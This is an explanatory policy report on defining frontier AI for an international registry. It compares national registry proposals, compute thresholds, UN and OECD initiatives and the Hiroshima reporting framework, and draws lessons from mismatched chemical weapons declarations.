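# Defining frontier AI for an international registry at the OECD or the United Nations

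## What would an international registry of frontier AI be, and does one exist?

An international registry of frontier AI would be a standing list, kept by an international body, of the world's most advanced AI models or systems, the organisations that develop them, and facts relevant to their safety. The obvious candidates to keep it are the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies. As of late 2026, neither keeps such a registry. It is still a proposal, and the most detailed designs for an AI registry are for national ones.

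Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, and general-purpose AI means AI that can perform many different tasks. No internationally agreed definition exists. A registry needs a more precise definition than this, because someone has to decide whether a particular model belongs on it.

Registries are common in other industries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry as a central database of products, services or economic actors, and gives many existing examples. Each has a rule for what must be entered, a set of required fields and a body that maintains it. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, applies to any substance that a company makes in the EU or imports into it in quantities above one tonne a year. The company must supply the substance's identity, uses and toxicology, and the European Chemicals Agency holds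 the file. The US Federal Select Agent program instead uses a named list of dangerous substances, and records who handles them and who has access. A registry also needs a duty to update, because otherwise it only records the situation on the date the information was collected.

Those entry rules rely on fixed measures, such as tonnes of solvent, whereas the frontier of AI moves quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models considered "frontier" a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The keeper of an AI registry would therefore have to either revise the entry rule repeatedly or let the list fill with models that are no longer at the frontier.

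### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained network itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A *system* is a model together with the software through which people use it and any added tools, instructions and safeguards. ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI has run a succession of different models in it. Many systems can also use the same model, so a list of models would be quite different from a list of systems.

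The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. Meta remains the developer of Llama 3 even when a bank adapts the model to answer its customers' questions. Llama 3 is also an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and modify them. McKernon and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights without the training data or training code, so calling the model "open source" would overstate its openness. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, its developer can cut off access until the flaw is fixed. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model once copies are in circulation, and a registry entry would identify who made the model but not who is running it.

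*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (*FLOP*). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. A *threshold* is a value of some measure above which a rule applies. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which recurs in proposals of this period, would exclude GPT-4, which used a fifth of that amount. Belfield uses compute as a proxy for capability because it is available sooner; governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

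### The registry proposals

Calls for AI registries led to a specific proposal in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made it in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president, Hadfield was a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the new models, and that companies could only guess at what their competitors were building. As a first step, they proposed finding out who was training the largest models.

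They proposed that each government set up its own registry for generative models above a threshold of size and capability "near and slightly above" that of GPT-4. The law would require developers to disclose, in confidence, a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model itself and the data files. Governments would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

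The scheme's force comes mostly from that last provision, which makes it a crime to use an unregistered model. It gives every business customer a reason to ask for proof of registration, and without it a developer struck off the register would lose very little. But it also ties the scheme to national law, because neither the UN nor the OECD can create such a crime by its own decision. An international registry would have to rely on its member states to pass and enforce the ban, or do without one.

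Hadfield and colleagues concede that most registrants would mean no harm. They count this as a benefit, since refusing to register would single out the developers who deserve a closer look. This is plausible for a company that sells access to its model, because its refusal would be visible. The argument seems weaker for a developer that trains a model quietly and uses it only in-house, because it has no customers who could ask for proof of registration.

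Fourteen months later Hadfield, as one of the four authors of *AI Model Registries*, returned with a much fuller version, on which Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated. McKernon and colleagues ask for the developer's legal name, business registration and emergency contact, and then for the following about the model:

- its size in parameters, a high-level description of its architecture, and which of its components are open;
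- the compute that went into training, retraining and post-training, and the general type of hardware;
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data;
- the security standards that protect its key components;
- what it does, how it scored in the developer's own evaluations, and how the developer monitors it after release.

They deliberately leave out licensing, which determines who may do something at all, and propose a registry that only records what developers already know about their models. They argue that safety testing and security standards for AI were too immature for anyone to enforce with confidence, so governments should first gather information and build up staff who can interpret it. A government could add licences later as a separate instrument. They do want fines for failing to register, set as a percentage of annual turnover, and like the 2023 proposal they want customers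 to check that a model is registered.

Their entry rule is where the problem of definition first shows up in numbers. They wanted a bar just above the most capable models of the day. No major harm had yet come from those models, they reasoned, and a higher bar would spare developers from filing papers on old work while still catching the next generation. Their worked example would require registration of any model that met at least one of these conditions:

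- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10¹² active parameters in use;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological sequences or cyber-attacks, or if the model has demonstrably lowered the barrier to entry in such a field.

The data threshold was about six times the size of the largest training set McKernon and colleagues knew of, that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, estimated at 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. All of the thresholds are proxies for dangerous capabilities. They would have preferred to test for those capabilities directly, but judged the tests of 2024 inadequate. They set the thresholds "just above the current generation" of models as of September 2024, and say that continual adjustment would be needed because better algorithms keep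 producing more capable models from the same compute.

Developers would have to register a model before giving members of the public access to it. Earlier registration would give regulators more warning, but also worse information and many entries for experiments that were never released. The proposal acknowledges that a model can do harm before release, through theft of its weights or a loss of control during testing, and says governments should eventually examine the development process too. It concludes that this would require far more administration than a first registry could handle.

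Deciding what counts as one model is also difficult. GPT-3 was already a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models carried the name. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a manufacturer register a drug once for all its dose strengths. A developer would register a family of models and fill in the complete form only for the most capable member on each measure. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous best by some margin (they suggest 20 per cent), and any version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every member would be subject to the same obligations as the most capable one. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

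One cited drawback of a registry is that its data would be sensitive. Training techniques and data sources are trade secrets, and some of the same details could help a careless or hostile group build a model. A national registry can keep this information in one secure office. The UN, with 193 member states, would first have to decide who may see it, so an international registry could probably ask for less information than a national one.

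### Proposals at the international level

The international proposals of the same years start instead from institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and discuss what an equivalent for AI might do. Registries of models hardly appear in them.

Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sort the possible international functions into four model institutions: a scientific commission, a body for standards and compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. They mention registration only once, briefly, when discussing how states could monitor compliance with common standards under the second model. The least intrusive method would be self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, and they note existing proposals to register training runs in this way,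 but do not specify what the entries would contain. More intrusive methods range up to inspections of large data centres. They expect states to find agreement harder as the methods become more intrusive, which suggests that a registry would be one of the easiest forms of international oversight for states to agree on.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, explicitly not firms or AI projects, if their rules and enforcement met an international minimum. A shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), explains that states would be under pressure to join because certified countries would refuse imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The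 organisation would list countries rather than models, but its standards would still have to define which AI they covered.

Belfield's plan is the most focused on hardware. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run, and an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. The plan's registry would list advanced chips, each with its own identifier. Chips are physical, expensive and come from very few suppliers. Belfield thinks international governance could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He says his case depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, which better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change.

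So in these works the registries of models are national, and the international bodies would list or certify something else. A short passage in *AI Model Registries* comes closest to proposing an international registry of models. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to collect compatible information, so that registering in several countries is hardly more work than registering in one. Countries might then recognise each other's registrations and eventually adopt a single international registry. McKernon and colleagues don't specify who would run it or when it would be set up.

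### What the United Nations proposed and what it set up

In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts the Secretary-General had convened the year before, made seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The seventh was to create an AI office inside the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. Such an office would be a natural place to keep a registry.

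The proposed UN AI office would mainly support the other six recommendations in the same report: a scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers and, to a lesser extent, a fund and a framework on training data. It would also talk to companies and civil society and advise the Secretary-General. Suggested products for its first year included a taxonomy of risks, a review of AI policies around the world and a map of the organisations involved. Its proposed tasks did not include a registry of frontier models.

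Two other proposals in the recommendations could be mistaken for a registry of frontier AI. The standards exchange was to maintain a "register of definitions and applicable standards" for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and the fund was to support a repository of AI models for people to use in pursuing the UN's development goals. The register is more relevant here because it could in principle have included an agreed definition of frontier AI. The Advisory Body also suggested that the policy dialogue take up risk thresholds across jurisdictions as an early priority.

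The Body deliberately kept its proposal modest. It reported that its consultations had not established a need for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. But it said that if the risks became more serious, a future agency might monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, and it warned that waiting for the threat to appear before responding might be too late. In a video message, published by the United Nations as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed all seven recommendations, including "a small AI Office" to assist the other initiatives.

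Member states created an office with a broader subject than AI and few staff. *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (UN ODET, 2025) reports that on 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which began work on 1 January 2025. The office covers AI, quantum computing and digital policy in general. *Who we are* (UN ODET) lists five parts of its mandate: advising the UN's leadership, advocating digital cooperation, hosting policy dialogue, coordinating the UN's many agencies, and following up the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. None of this involves a list of models or obliges developers to file anything. *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, from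 CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, reports that the Secretary-General asked for ten new posts, but the UN's advisory committee on budgets recommended against all ten for the time being, and the Assembly's budget committee followed its guidance.

In 2025 the General Assembly turned two of the Advisory Body's other ideas into institutions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly has appointed the Panel's 40 members, according to an item of 12 February 2026 in UN ODET's *News and Resources*, and UN ODET's *News* reports that the first Global Dialogue has since met in Geneva. The Panel assesses the science, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments. Either could discuss what frontier AI means, but neither collects entries from developers. The negotiations over their terms of reference show how wary governments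 were of binding themselves. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that one draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The next draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration of common understandings, and the final text replaced that with an input to a later review of the Global Digital Compact. The Secretariat was to support both bodies within its existing resources.

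Calls for a new international institution have continued in 2026, but for now the closest thing to an international registry is the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework. Organisations voluntarily report how they apply the code of conduct for advanced AI drawn up by the G7 group of large democracies. The framework has an administrator and a standard set of questions, which is more than the UN has. But it lacks the kind of entry rule a registry needs. It sets no numerical threshold for "advanced AI systems", its reports describe organisations' practices more than individual models, and developers can choose not to submit one.

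## Why could a registry not simply combine each country's own list?

Combining national lists would be the quickest way to build an international registry, but developers would be listed for different reasons, and most uses of a registry depend on the reason being the same. The EU and California already have rules that identify developers of very capable models, and other governments may write their own. Each could send its names to the OECD or the UN, which could combine them without governments having to agree on a definition or change their laws.

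### What a shared definition is for

The most basic use of a definition is to settle who has to register. A developer needs to work this out from facts it already has. If developers have to register only when their own government tells them to, a developer in a country without a rule never has to register, however capable its model is. A developer that sells in three countries may have to apply three different tests to one model.

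A shared definition also makes entries comparable. Suppose two governments both ask developers to report training compute, but one counts only the main training run and the other also counts later fine-tuning. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run and 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning would truthfully report 9 × 10²⁴ to the first government and 1.1 × 10²⁵ to the second. If both had set their threshold at 10²⁵, the model would appear only on the second government's list. Governments therefore have to agree on what to count as well as on the threshold.

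If entries are comparable, a registry can be used to count the frontier models in each country, which is probably the first thing a government would want to learn from it. The total will be too high if one model appears twice under different names, which happens easily when one country lists models and another lists companies. It will be too low if a model falls outside every national rule. These errors can also cancel out, so the total can look right even when the entries are wrong.

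The last use is reliance, where one government accepts another's entry and spares the developer a second filing. McKernon and colleagues suggested such reliance when they proposed that countries recognise each other's registrations. *AI risk thresholds*, which the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, goes further and suggests "adequacy decisions". These would let a model into a country's market without further procedures if another country with adequate AI legislation had already declared it low-risk. The paper also asks governments to agree on definitions of key terms, including frontier AI, and adequacy decisions seem to me to require that agreement.

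A government that accepts another country's entry also accepts that country's judgement about which models needed examining. If a country examines only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the absence of a model below that threshold from its files doesn't show that anyone there examined it.

### Three developers and three rules

A combined list can mislead even when every government applies its own rule correctly, as in this invented example. Developer A has annual revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developer B has annual revenue of $300 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer C's model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the least of the three, but it scores highest on tests of hacking ability, perhaps because C trained it mostly on security work.

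The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A third, imaginary government lists any model that scores above a set threshold on a cyber-capability test, and only C's model does. In this example, all three developers sell everywhere, each government publishes the names its rule covers, and the EU has not used its power to designate a model below its compute threshold.

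| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | EU presumption | California | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $2 billion | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| B | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $300 million | Listed | Listed, lighter duties | Not listed |
| C | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not relevant | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Each of the three appears on at least one list, but none appears on every list. Someone who saw only the combined file could draw several wrong conclusions.

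A quick count of the four listings gives four models, though there are only three. This mistake is easy to make if the EU lists B's model by product name and California lists B by company name.

The number of listings is a poor guide to which case is more serious. B is on two lists, but they give almost the same information, since any model above 10²⁶ FLOP is also above 10²⁵. C has the model that is best at hacking, but it is on only one list because only one of the three governments tests for that.

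California never examined A's model because the model used too little compute. A's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference, since the revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute test. But a foreign official who doesn't see A on California's list might assume that California examined the model and found no problem. The official might also assume that B has the full set of duties in California because it is on the list, although B's revenue is too small for that.

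Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the third government repealed its cyber rule, C would drop out of the file and the world would seem to have one fewer frontier developer, even though C's model was as capable as before.

The example is designed to produce disagreement. A company with a very large model, high revenue and strong hacking scores would be on all three lists, and a combined file would work well enough for companies like that. It works worst for smaller developers, specialists and newcomers, whom other governments are also least likely to know about already.

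### What happened with chemical weapons declarations

Governments have combined national declarations for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics. Every year each state declares to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported and exported, and which countries it traded with. The OPCW can then compare both countries' accounts of the same trade.

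The two countries' declarations usually don't match. The OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between member states in the declarations for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the quantity at which a state must declare them, and 567 of those 807 (70 per cent), involving 89 states, showed discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same share for 2019, 581 out of 817, or 71 per cent. The gaps are too large to be rounding errors, because the OPCW records a discrepancy only if the gap is larger than the declaration threshold for that chemical, which is 30 tonnes for anything in Schedule 3.

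One cause is that states have used different concentration limits. Companies often trade these chemicals in mixtures, so states need a rule for when a mixture is too dilute to count. The treaty left that rule to later guidelines. In 2000 the member states agreed that nobody need declare a mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of a precursor (an ingredient for making a weapon) listed in part B of Schedule 2. For part A of Schedule 2, which covers three highly toxic chemicals, they had no limit. OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), a handbook for the officials who fill in the forms, still described guidelines for part A as under consideration, eleven years after the treaty came into force.

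OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the effect with an example of two states trading a precursor. The exporting state declares any mixture with more than 10 per cent of the chemical, while the importing state uses the agreed limit of 30 per cent. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne difference comes from mixtures that only the exporter counts, and neither state has hidden anything.

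Neither has broken the rules. The OPCW allows states to set a stricter limit than the agreed one and treats only a looser limit as an error. A common minimum that countries may exceed is probably the easiest kind of AI definition for governments to accept, but the chemical example suggests that national lists can still differ under such an arrangement.

In the same guidance's second example, both states use the same threshold, but their figures still don't match. Each state requires a company to report its trade in a precursor only if it trades at least one tonne, when the threshold should apply to the country's total. The exporting state declares only 1.2 tonnes because its trade is split among several companies, some of which trade too little to report. The importing state declares 2.6 tonnes. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could cause a similar mismatch if one country applied it to each model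 and another to a whole family of models.

#### The 2009 guideline

The member states finally set a limit for part A in December 2009. Under the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), a mixture containing 1 per cent or less of such a chemical needs no declaration. A mixture containing between 1 and 10 per cent needs none if the annual amount stays below ten times the ordinary declaration threshold. The decision's stated reasons include uniform implementation and a common approach. The OPCW's scientific advisers had reported on the technical side in 2001.

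National laws still differed after the agreement. The United States had kept a 30 per cent limit for these chemicals since 1999, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, asked in 2011 for public comments on lowering it. The limit did not change until July 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023). It fell only to 10 per cent because a 1998 law forbids routine reporting requirements for anything more dilute. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, uses 1 per cent, so a large consignment with a 5 per cent concentration of one of these chemicals would count in India but not in the United States. Quantity thresholds vary too. The UK has no minimum threshold for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. In July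 2025, more than fifteen years after the decision, the OPCW was still asking states whether they had implemented it, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

#### How much the limits explain

The 2009 guideline probably accounts for very few of the 567 discrepancies, because it covers three chemicals with hardly any legitimate trade. The OPCW's figure covers all causes, many of which have nothing to do with definitions. According to its guidance, drafting errors are among the most frequent. Officials enter kilograms as tonnes, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can also produce a discrepancy in both years.

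*Chemical Weapons Convention*, by two OPCW staff members, Rautenbach and Kumar, lists six likely causes. Two are problems of definition: different approaches to mixtures and different understandings of "import" and "export". An agreed definition would do little about the other four: weak national legislation, traders and customs officers who don't know the rules, shipments at the end of the year, and clerical mistakes.

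The case of "import" and "export" shows that a shared definition on paper is not enough to make national declarations agree. The treaty defines production, processing and consumption, but in 2008 its members still had no agreed meaning for these two words. A country could declare a chemical that only passed through one of its ports. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) defined both words as physical movement between countries, excluding transit. But the guidelines are voluntary, and fifteen years later 70 per cent of the larger transfers still did not match. The share might have been higher without the guidelines.

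Declarations of Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both sides had reported 28 of them. The rules are stricter, since both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before every shipment. The comparison is imperfect, because there are also very few shipments and officials presumably take more care over sarin than over an ingredient in plastics. Still, it seems easier for two governments to report the same event than to arrive separately at the same annual total.

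A registry that combined national lists might not detect when a government left a model out. The OPCW can detect a missing chemical shipment because each shipment has a sender and a receiver, so if one government omits it, the other's report reveals the omission. An AI model has only its developer, so there may be no second government's declaration to check against.

### Keeping the national categories side by side

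A better version of the national-lists idea is a *federated registry*, which would leave each country in charge of its own category and show all the categories side by side instead of merging them. Each model would have one row, with a column for each jurisdiction giving the model's status there, the rule behind it and the date. A conversion table would explain how the categories relate. The table above is a small version of such a registry, and its readers can avoid most of the mistakes described earlier. They can see that A is missing from California's list because of its compute, and that B is one developer on two lists.

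This is close to what UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for in November 2026, although he was speaking about AI safety in general, not a registry. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming that one model suits every country. He wanted countries to make their approaches work together through common terminology and comparable assessments, and to share lessons from serious incidents.

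The chemical weapons case gives this approach some support. Members of an existing treaty took twelve years to agree on a concentration limit for three chemicals, and the United States took another thirteen to move part of the way towards it. Frontier models go out of date far faster, so a registry that waited for every country to adopt the same definition might open with a list of obsolete models, or never open. A federated registry could start with existing laws. When a country changed its threshold, the keeper would update only one column.

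A combined list would let officials, researchers and rival developers see in one place which governments cover a given model and which do not. The disagreements would also be useful information. If A's model were under scrutiny in the EU but outside the rules in California, California legislators could see that and decide whether it was a problem.

The conversion table is the weak part because it works only when two rules use the same measure, and then only in one direction. If both governments count compute the same way, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must also be above 10²⁵, but a model above 10²⁵ may not be above 10²⁶. The table cannot convert between different measures, such as C's hacking score and A's compute.

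The registry could avoid this problem by recording the measurements themselves and not just "listed" or "not listed", but only if governments had those measurements. With C's compute and A's hacking score on file, any government could apply its own threshold to every entry. A government generally has only the information that its own law requires developers to supply. The country with the cyber test may never have asked C about compute, and the EU and California may hold no comparable hacking score for A. Those fields would stay blank unless developers had to file the same facts everywhere. Someone would then have to decide which developers had to file, which would amount to a shared entry rule.

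A federated registry, which combines national lists, could not give a complete count. It could report, for example, that three models each appear on at least one participating government's list. That number would depend on which governments take part and how strict their rules are. It would rise if a country with a low threshold joined, and it would leave out any capable model developed and sold only in a country with no rule.

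A combined list also could not make duties equal. B would still have lighter obligations in California than a richer company with an identical model, and A would have none there. A shared definition would not make duties equal by itself either, because national laws would still have to attach the same duties to it. But legislators need to agree on what the category includes before they can do that.

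The two approaches can be combined. The OPCW's 2008 decision defined import and export "solely for the purposes of submitting declarations" and left national law unchanged. Governments could do the same with frontier AI by agreeing on one narrow category for the registry's count and keeping their own categories in the other columns. This would require much less agreement than a common law would. Governments would also have to make sure that developers and officials used the shared definition, since failure to do so has often caused problems with chemical weapons declarations.

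## What have the OECD, the G7 and the UN defined so far?

The OECD has agreed on a definition of an AI system, and the G7 uses the phrase "advanced AI systems" for the most capable ones. A developer could not use either to work out whether its model belongs on a registry of frontier AI. The UN has not adopted a definition of frontier AI.

### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019, in its Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles that governments endorse. Its member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, in pursuit of "explicit or implicit objectives". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in their autonomy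 (how much they do without a person) and their adaptiveness (how far they keep changing after release).

The OECD's definition separates AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". A payroll program multiplies hours by an hourly wage because a programmer wrote out that step, whereas a spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be junk using patterns it learned from examples. The boundary is less clear for knowledge-based approaches, which the OECD also counts as AI even though people write the rules that the program reasons from, as in medical expert systems that are decades old.

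The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered only systems with human-defined objectives. In 2023 the members dropped that condition, so the definition now allows for objectives that a model learns from its training data. They also added "content" to the list of outputs, which makes clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators. The wider definition still doesn't separate frontier AI from other AI, because a spam filter and GPT-4 both meet it.

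| Element | Spam filter | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on a mail server | Runs in a data centre |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Keep junk out of the inbox | Produce answers that people find useful |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Scores a new message using patterns from old ones | Predicts a continuation of the user's text |
| Type of output | Prediction or decision | Mostly content |
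| Can influence an environment | Moves a message to the junk folder | Writes code that someone then runs |
| Some level of autonomy and adaptiveness | Sorts mail unaided and may learn from corrections | Depends on the system built around it |

Both meet every element, because none measures capability. Autonomy comes closest, but the OECD sets no minimum for it, and a simple robot vacuum cleaner may act with less supervision than a frontier chatbot.

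The OECD definition covers AI systems in general and does not single out frontier AI. The explanatory memorandum on the definition gives its goal as settling what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the OECD Recommendation, whose principles are meant for AI of every kind. The memorandum also accepts that people who apply the definition may need extra criteria to narrow it. A registry could therefore start from the OECD wording and add a criterion for frontier AI. Governments still disagree about that criterion, which is the harder part of the definition.

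In 2024, the OECD and the UN lacked common ground even on basic terms. That March, the OECD (2024) commented on the interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. It suggested that the Body state what "AI", "AI systems" and "AI governance" meant in the report, and offered its own memorandum as a source. It also argued that AI laws need definitions to work together across borders.

The OECD had good reason to ask, because someone would have had to decide which models to assess under the interim report's proposals. The Body proposed that international governance should include assessing existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from "untenable" risk to low or no risk, and it thought institutions could start within six to twelve months. The OECD replied that its 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems could help to define such risk thresholds, and offered joint workshops. The Body's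 final recommendations did not include a ranking of models.

### "Advanced AI systems" in the Hiroshima code

The G7 came closer to describing frontier AI in October 2023, at the end of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives voluntary guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The G7 then shortens the whole description to "advanced AI systems".

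The word "most" implies a ranking, but the G7 didn't set a cutoff. The developer of the world's fiftieth most capable model could reasonably think that it was covered, or that it wasn't. The developer also couldn't tell whether a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 should still count in 2026.

Two documents that the G7 issued alongside the code have slightly different wording. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are for organisations "developing and using" such systems, so they cover a bank that runs its customer service on GPT-4, even though the bank has developed nothing that the code covers. The *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) refers to advanced AI systems, "in particular, foundation models and generative AI", but leaves out the code's "most", so a modest image generator fits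 its description better than the code's.

This looseness does little harm in a voluntary code, because it isn't a problem if a company follows good safety practices when it didn't have to. It would matter much more in a registry that requires developers to file, because a developer could break the rule without knowing that it applied.

### Who has reported to the OECD

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor which organisations applied the code. In February 2025 the OECD responded by launching the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questionnaire is open to developers, providers and deployers (organisations that put AI to use) of advanced AI systems.

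The first batch of reports, published in April 2025, came from 19 companies, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covered 20 organisations later that year. The total for 2025 was 25 reports.

The first organizations to submit reports were a mixed group. *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), names 17 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies (among them the telecoms firms NTT, KDDI and SoftBank) and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD's list dates the school's report to 5 April 2025, ten days before those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) from Brookings, an American think tank, also lists Amazon and MGOIT, a Romanian micro-enterprise. The OECD (2025)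 described the group as technology and telecommunications companies together with "advisory, research, and educational institutions".

The school broke no rule by reporting. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says staff will check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't check the substance of the answers or how advanced the organisation's AI is. The OECD also warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The eligibility check would be a problem for a worldwide registry, since it could exclude a frontier developer because of its location.

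Researchers at Brookings reviewed the first cycle using the reports, surveys and interviews. They found that the flexible format had attracted a diverse set of organisations but made their reports hard to compare, and that organisations were unsure who the reports were for.

The OECD has since broadened the framework with version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) now asks model developers, application developers and deployers different questions, and has simplified the form with small and medium-sized firms in mind. Its launch statement describes the aim as extending the framework "beyond large model developers". By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the online clothes retailer Zalando and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

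The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, gives the latest count. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, more than in all of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges. The OECD originally encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be part of its next review. It is now accepting reports for a forthcoming analysis until 15 January 2027, so the number may rise.

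A second OECD article, *Governing agentic AI*, reports that 26 of the 31 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in areas such as customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces. One is a micro-enterprise that checks which other systems each of its AI tools can reach. Both articles describe the group as working with "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 used that phrase in 2023 for the top of the field, but three years later the OECD applies it to almost any organisation that uses modern AI and wants to report.

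### Could developers select themselves?

A registry could copy this arrangement and list the developers that volunteered. Governments would not have to agree on a threshold or keep it up to date. Developers also know their own models better than officials do. Developer C in the earlier example, whose small model was the best at hacking, could register even though that model fell below every compute threshold.

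But the resulting list would include organisations with no frontier model and leave out any frontier developer that preferred not to file. With Version 2.0, the keeper could remove some of the organisations that don't belong by showing only those that report as model developers, but some of the remaining ones would still have small or specialised models.

The missing developers are a harder problem, because an official can't tell whether a company that is absent from a voluntary list has no frontier model or chose not to report. Hadfield and colleagues saw a refusal to register as a warning sign, but officials can recognize a refusal only if a rule required the company to register.

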